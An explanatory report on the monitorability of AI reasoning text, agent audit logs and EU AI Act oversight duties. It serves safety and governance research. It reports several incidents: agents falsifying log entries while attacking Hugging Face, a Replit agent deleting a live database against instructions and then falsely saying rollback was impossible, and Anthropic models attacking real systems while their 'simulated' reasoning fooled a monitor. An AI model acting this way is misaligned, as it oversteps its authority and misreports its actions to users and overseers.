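AISI also found that recent models control their reasoning better than earlier ones, though according to 凤凰网科技 they still find this hard to sustain when the text runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to models given explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models leave things out on their own in ordinary use. These tests make the absence of a worrying remark weaker evidence that there was nothing to worry about, but they don't give users reason to assume that an agent is hiding something.

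It is also unclear how closely control and monitorability are connected. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the rule the models had to follow and the monitoring test used. For example, a model might be better than other models at avoiding a particular word but no better at concealing a decision.

### What makes models harder to monitor

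OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines how different stages of a model's development affect both abilities. The researchers treat these abilities as stand-ins for monitorability, which they did not measure directly.

The ability to reason without writing improved with better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its *perplexity*, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Some changes to the model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, could increase the model's control over the text, as could training on text written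 by other models.

Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more capable. This is uncomfortable because lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals. A developer could avoid rewarding a model for tidy reasoning text, but it can't easily choose to make its base model worse at predicting language. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all the leading labs to publish their own figures.

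People disagree about whether general progress explains all of the recent decline. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability and says that neither changes in architecture nor direct training on the reasoning text caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for that and that something else must have changed. One possible cause is *recurrent depth*, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network several times before the model writes anything. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little of it, with minimal effect. The commentary also points out that OpenAI's March study found that more reinforcement learning reduced control, yet Astra has had more of it and shows greater control. This is puzzling, but it doesn't identify a cause, and the November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control makes it less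 surprising.

The cause matters because some causes are easier to reverse. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives more reason for hope than either side. Its method trains models to write more informative reasoning without feedback from a monitor, so they don't learn to evade a particular one. It largely restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, and in models they hadn't degraded, it improved prediction of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. These were research tests, and it is still unclear whether the method works on a frontier model that can do most of a task internally. Even if training makes a model write more, the extra text may not be what produced the answer.

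### What a reasoning summary leaves out

Most users of the leading American products never see the reasoning text that these tests examine. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews what AI companies let their customers monitor, notes that OpenAI tells developers how many reasoning tokens a model used. A developer might, for example, learn that the model wrote 8,000 reasoning tokens but receive only a one-paragraph summary of them.

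A summary can drop details that faithfulness tests look for, such as a doubt, an option the model rejected too quickly, or a passing reference to a label on a page. Suppose the full text mentions an influence in 80% of cases, and the summary keeps 60% of those mentions. The user would see the influence mentioned in 48% of cases, even though the model is fairly faithful. The user also can't tell whether a missing reason was absent from the original or lost in the summary.

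Someone who reads only the final answer misses most mentions of the hints. Young searched for words associated with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the visible answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in what they show. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that answers, like agents' self-reports, are short and leave out most of the working.

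When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited user experience, its competitive advantage and the wish to keep monitoring possible as reasons for withholding the raw reasoning text. Withholding the text protects its competitive advantage because a rival could train a model on it. Anthropic's developer guide has said that summaries prevent misuse, without explaining much further.

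Another argument for hiding raw reasoning is that it keeps the text useful for monitoring. Raw reasoning may contain offensive or embarrassing material. If users could see it, the company would be under pressure to train the model to keep it presentable, and the model might learn to leave out exactly what a monitor needs to find. This is a good reason not to train the text for appearance, but it doesn't require hiding it from everyone. A company could show it with a warning to users who ask, or share it with independent researchers. Hiding the text also leaves users relying on the company to read it and act on what it finds.

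Neither company appears to have published a measurement of how well its summaries match the original reasoning, and outsiders can't measure this without the raw text. Researchers could estimate how much summarising tends to lose by running a hint test on open models, having another model summarise the reasoning, and counting how many acknowledgements of the hint remain. This wouldn't show how good any company's own summariser is.

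Some proposals call for more disclosure about the original text. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish standard monitorability evaluations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a sequence of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each, so that outsiders could see which condition failed first. Good scores on these measures would still reveal little about the summaries users actually read.

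### Thought, or an imperfect window

Researchers disagree about what reasoning text is. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the false-trust experiment described earlier, argues that people shouldn't read it as thought. In his view, it is a series of tokens that helps a model reach a good answer, and it resembles human working mostly because the model was trained on human writing. As evidence, his group trained small models to solve mazes, some on the correct steps for each maze and others on steps from a different maze. The models trained on mismatched steps did about as well, so intermediate text can improve a model's answers without describing how to get them.

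*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by a large group of researchers from across the field, takes a more favourable view. It accepts that the text is incomplete and that monitoring it will miss some misbehaviour, but considers monitoring promising enough to use alongside other safety methods. It also warns that the opportunity to monitor is fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, endorsed it more recently in *Red Alert* (2026), where he agrees that such monitoring is imperfect and objects to techniques that would make it harder.

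The two positions are more compatible than they sound. The maze experiments show that text can help without meaning what it seems to mean, but not that the text large models write is always like this. In the television question, changing one number in the working changed the model's next calculation in the way arithmetic requires, and its final answer changed too. A monitor that predicts behaviour from text is useful, but its success doesn't show that the text is a record of the model's thinking.

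In practice, the two sides differ over how a reader should treat reassuring text. If the museum agent writes that it is guessing the child's ticket price, the user has a good reason to check the price, and Kambhampati's objection hardly matters. If it writes that it compared all the options and chose the best one for the family, the objection matters a great deal, because a user who trusts that statement is accepting the model's account of its own motives. It therefore makes sense to follow up on worrying remarks but give reassuring ones little weight without other evidence.

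### Translating internal activity into text

If models do more of their reasoning internally, researchers could try to read it there. As a model processes text, it represents its current state as *activations*, which are long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into sentences.

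The system uses two copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In training, both copies receive more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. For the museum run, the verbalizer might write that a family is planning an outing and the page recommends 11:30. If leaving out the recommendation made the activation harder to rebuild, the verbalizer would learn to include it.

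The descriptions became more informative over training in all three Claude models tested. When the researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases, supported by other methods, where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down. This gives the method an advantage over reasoning text, which can't reveal what the model never wrote.

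The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true or readable. A false detail might survive because the reconstructor has learned to ignore it. The verbalizer is also a language model, and can produce a plausible sentence with little basis in the numbers. Users could therefore trust a fluent description just as some trusted fluent reasoning.

Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is showing more promise. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

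Even a perfect translation would not fully explain why the agent chose the 11:30 museum slot. It might show that the model had registered the "most popular" label when it chose, but the model had just read the page, so the label would probably be in its activations whether or not it affected the choice. To find out whether it did, a researcher would still have to change the label, or the activations that represent it, and see whether the agent picked a different time.

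## Using traces to investigate incidents and meet legal duties

An investigator reading a trace after an agent has caused harm needs to know what happened, who allowed it and whether it could happen again, and may have to convince someone who disputes the findings. The museum family only needed to know whether the booking was right. A display that serves a user well during a run may therefore be of little use in an audit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents have an advantage over human workers because developers can design them to record their own activity automatically and in detail.

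### What an audit record needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says investigators would want to see the agent's instructions, everything it read, its reasoning text, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software. They would also want the state of each tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For the museum booking, this would show when the page changed Saturday to Friday. Investigators may also need to rerun the task, which requires the exact version of the model and its settings.

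Complete coverage also requires knowing which runs to look at. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August 2026 it found a fourth incident among them. That run dated from January, so the trace had existed for about seven months before anyone noticed the incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

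The times in a record have to be reliable because they establish the order of events. If a manager approved a payment at 10:05 and the agent made it at 10:04, the approval came too late. Agents also must not be able to alter the record, and a recent case shows that this isn't guaranteed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how three outside researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The researchers had to reconstruct the times, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries to show a different command from the one they had run. All the falsification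 the researchers saw was small in scale.

An action log is therefore independent of the model only if the agent can't interfere with it. Copying each entry to a separate system immediately would stop an agent from changing it later, but wouldn't correct an entry that was false when it was written. To catch a false entry, an investigator needs a record from another source, such as the museum's own booking system.

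Finally, someone has to keep the record long enough for investigators to use it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. If a family booked on 1 May for 12 June and discovered the wrong date 42 days later, a 30-day log would already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation requires it, and keeping logs longer for riskier work such as purchases.

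### An accurate log that leaves responsibility open

Suppose the museum uses agents to buy supplies, and its log contains this entry: "09:14, purchasing account ordered 500 folding chairs at £20 each; supplier accepted." The entry is accurate, but the museum needed only 50 chairs and now owes £10,000 instead of £1,000.

The log entry for 500 chairs doesn't establish who was responsible for the mistake. It would be the same whether the events officer typed an extra zero or the agent misread the request, and whether a manager approved 500 chairs or approved a message that said 50.

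Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four types of record that would help to tell these cases apart. All four share an identifier, so an auditor can connect a request with the actions that followed. The last column applies their scheme to the chairs.

| Record | What it covers | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies and approvals | 09:02: the events officer asks for 50 chairs |
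| Authorisation transition | Changes in what an agent may do | 09:08: the finance manager raises the agent's spending limit from £2,000 to £12,000 for a different order |
| Delegation | Authority that one agent passes to another | 09:10: the purchasing agent lets a second agent order chairs, with no limit on the number |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | 09:14: the supplier receives an order for 500 chairs from the second agent |

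The auditor can now see that the officer asked for the right number and that nobody approved 500. The manager's change made the larger payment possible, and the purchasing agent passed on its authority without a limit. Contracts and the law must still settle whether the museum, the agent's developer or anyone else should bear the cost, but the parties would at least have the same facts.

In this design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. The supplier's record describes the order it received, not the one the agent reported placing. A separate auditing service collects the records. It can add evidence of which software produced them and register them in a log whose entries no one can change. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if a service's operator refuses to record what happened, if all the operators collude,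 or if the problem is the model's own goals.

Two people from Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT submitted the document in May 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an early proposal, and much of the detail depends on further specifications. The May version expired on 19 November 2026, as such drafts do after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. Its intended status was only "informational", and it was never a standard.

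### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Some of the agent's statements afterwards were true, some were false, and some could not be tested.

| What the agent told Lemkin | What other evidence showed |
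|---|---|
| It had deleted the data against explicit instructions | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data |
| It had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible | The rollback worked |
| It had "panicked instead of thinking" | No published evidence could confirm or refute this |

LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's posts reporting the agent's claim about the rollback and then correcting it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

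A false claim that nothing can be undone is particularly harmful, because a user who believes it may not try. An accurate log would have shown that the agent deleted the database, but not whether Replit had a usable copy, so Lemkin had to test the claim by attempting the rollback.

It is also unclear why the agent made the claim. According to Fortune, Lemkin suspected that it had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and the outcome is consistent with both. The remark about panicking, reported by Tom's Hardware, is even weaker evidence, because the agent made it when Lemkin asked for an explanation afterwards.

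Masad's response included automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan. These changes make such mistakes harder to make and easier to reverse, without relying on the user to notice something in a trace.

### What Anthropic learned from its transcripts

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) covers the four incidents that Anthropic's searches had found. In the tests, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic could read the models' actions, the results and the models' reasoning text, in runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours.

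In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had often written in their reasoning text that the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on this text in making such a strong claim about the models' beliefs. It now described their reasoning as biased towards continuing the task and their behaviour as reckless.

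The evidence for the change came mostly from experiments with the transcripts. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way.

The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from a point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan. When they added stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model wrote that they might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. If its stated belief had been driving its actions, it should have stopped much more often when the evidence was stronger. When a message said outright that it was on the public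 internet, it always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. The model's belief evidently had some effect on its actions, but the evidence had to be too explicit for it to explain away.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the reasoning text was a better guide. In it, the model described the target as a real company that was part of the exercise. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%. This is what one would expect if the model had acted because it thought it had permission, as its reasoning suggested.

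A transcript records what a model did once, which may not be what it usually does. In one run, an unreleased research model recognised a real company's name near the end, declared the company out of bounds and stopped attacking it. When the researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript alone could lead a reader to overestimate how reliably the model stops when it realises its target is real.

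These methods did not settle what Mythos 5 actually believed. Anthropic translated the model's internal activity into text for 234 actions where its reasoning mentioned a simulation. In 44 (19%), the translation indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this only as weak evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they could not find a single cause in the model's training. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and it has given METR access to investigate independently.

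The reasoning text could also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning text was removed. For the research model, however, the monitor detected the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. It would probably be safest to run such monitors both with and without the reasoning text and investigate an alarm from either.

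### What case reports leave out

These cases show that traces can help investigators, but published incidents can't show how often they do. Cases where a trace prevented harm rarely become public, because a user who spots a wrong date in a trace and fixes it has nothing to report. Cases where the trace contained a mistake that nobody found rarely become public either.

Public databases are also selective, because many of their cases come from the news. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases don't contain the logs and system details an investigator would need. The databases can also contain basic factual errors. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry reports that the Replit incident caused significant data loss, although Lemkin got the data back.

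Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test. This is a rate of misbehaviour in an unusual test with safeguards switched off. Measuring how much traces help investigators would require a different study, perhaps one comparing how many causes investigators correctly identify in the same incidents with and without parts of the record.

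A thorough investigation may need more than complete logs. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and interview staff.

### Who else should see what agents do

So far the readers of a trace have been users, developers and investigators. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, ask what banks, regulators and the wider public need to know about agents in use. They examine three measures:

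- An *agent identifier* tells others that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. A company running an agent could send a bank an identifier with each payment.
- *Real-time monitoring* checks activity as it happens, using people or software. It could hold any payment above a certain amount until the user approves it.
- *Activity logs* record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, so that people can look for harm that became apparent only later.

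Identifiers, monitoring and logs each have gaps that the others partly fill. In a blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan expects monitoring to work best when an action clearly breaks a rule. An agent that books a museum visit for Friday by mistake breaks no rule, so a general monitor would probably let the booking pass, but a log would allow someone to find the cause later. An identifier wouldn't correct the date, but it would show the museum that an agent had made the booking, and the museum might then ask the user to confirm the day.

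The company running an agent is usually in the best position to do this, because it can see all the agent's inputs and outputs. But when people run agents on their own computers, nobody else can see these. Chan suggests that banks and other services could then require proof that an agent has suitable safeguards.

This would give those services, and the companies they approve, a good deal of power. If banks accepted only agents from a few large firms, users might be unable to choose one that served them better. Whoever held the logs could also use them for surveillance or sell the data. Chan and colleagues don't recommend introducing the measures immediately and call for more work on these harms. The blog post suggests limiting the measures to high-stakes areas such as finance and law, or recording that an agent used a tool without recording exactly what it did.

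Collecting less protects people's privacy, but it can make an investigation impossible. A log showing only that the agent "used the museum website" reveals little about the family, but it also leaves out the date. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose storing only a *hash* of sensitive content in the shared log. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing the text almost certainly changes the code. An auditor could use it to check that a conversation handed over later is the original. But if someone has deleted the conversation, the auditor can't recover it from the hash.

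Even a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. An auditor can use a shared identifier to connect the museum's chair order across several companies, but those companies could also use shared identifiers to connect a person's bookings, payments and messages. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them or, where nobody needs to link the records, using a different identifier for each service.

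### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules on logging and oversight for systems it classes as *high-risk*. It has no separate category for agents and classifies systems mainly by their purpose. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as certain medical devices, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it builds profiles of people.

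An agent that books museum tickets or edits ordinary code is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably is. An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank applicants may also take on the legal duties of a *provider*, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market. A *deployer* is an organisation or person using a system professionally, so the family booking museum tickets isn't one.

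Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 sets specific minimum contents, including the times of use and who verified the results, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doesn't mention reasoning text or require a live view. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack some of the authorisation records in the chair example.

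Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and how to collect, store and interpret its logs. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

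### Whether a trace would satisfy the oversight duty

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It lists five things overseers should be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The other columns compare this list with what a trace can offer.

| The overseer should be able to | What a trace offers | What else they need |
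|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect problems | The steps of each run | Error rates, known weaknesses and comparisons across runs |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Little, and it may add to the tendency | Training and enough time |
| Interpret its output correctly | Some of the evidence behind the output | An explanation of what scores and rankings mean |
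| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Details of what to reverse | The controls and the authority to use them |
| Interrupt it safely | Signs that something is going wrong | A working stop control |

On this reading, a trace alone would not satisfy the duty. A company that displayed every step but gave nobody the power to stop the agent would not comply, even if its staff read everything. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to decide how much oversight is enough. The answer will vary with the risk. If a trained person already has the power to reject each result, a good trace might be the main thing the company still needs in order to comply.

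In the experiments described earlier, people often missed errors even when they could see the steps, which makes it harder to argue that displaying the steps is effective oversight. A provider would have a stronger case if it tested its display with the kind of people who would use it and measured how many errors they caught and stopped.

Some problems also can't be seen in any single trace. Suppose an agent screens 400 job applicants, 40 of whom have taken a long break from work. It rejects 30 of those 40 (75%) and 180 of the other 360 (50%). The trace for each rejection includes a sensible reason, such as a lack of recent experience, and a recruiter who reads the traces one at a time may agree with every decision. Someone has to compare the results for all 400 applicants to notice that the agent rejects people with career breaks more often. That person also needs the authority to reopen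 the rejections.
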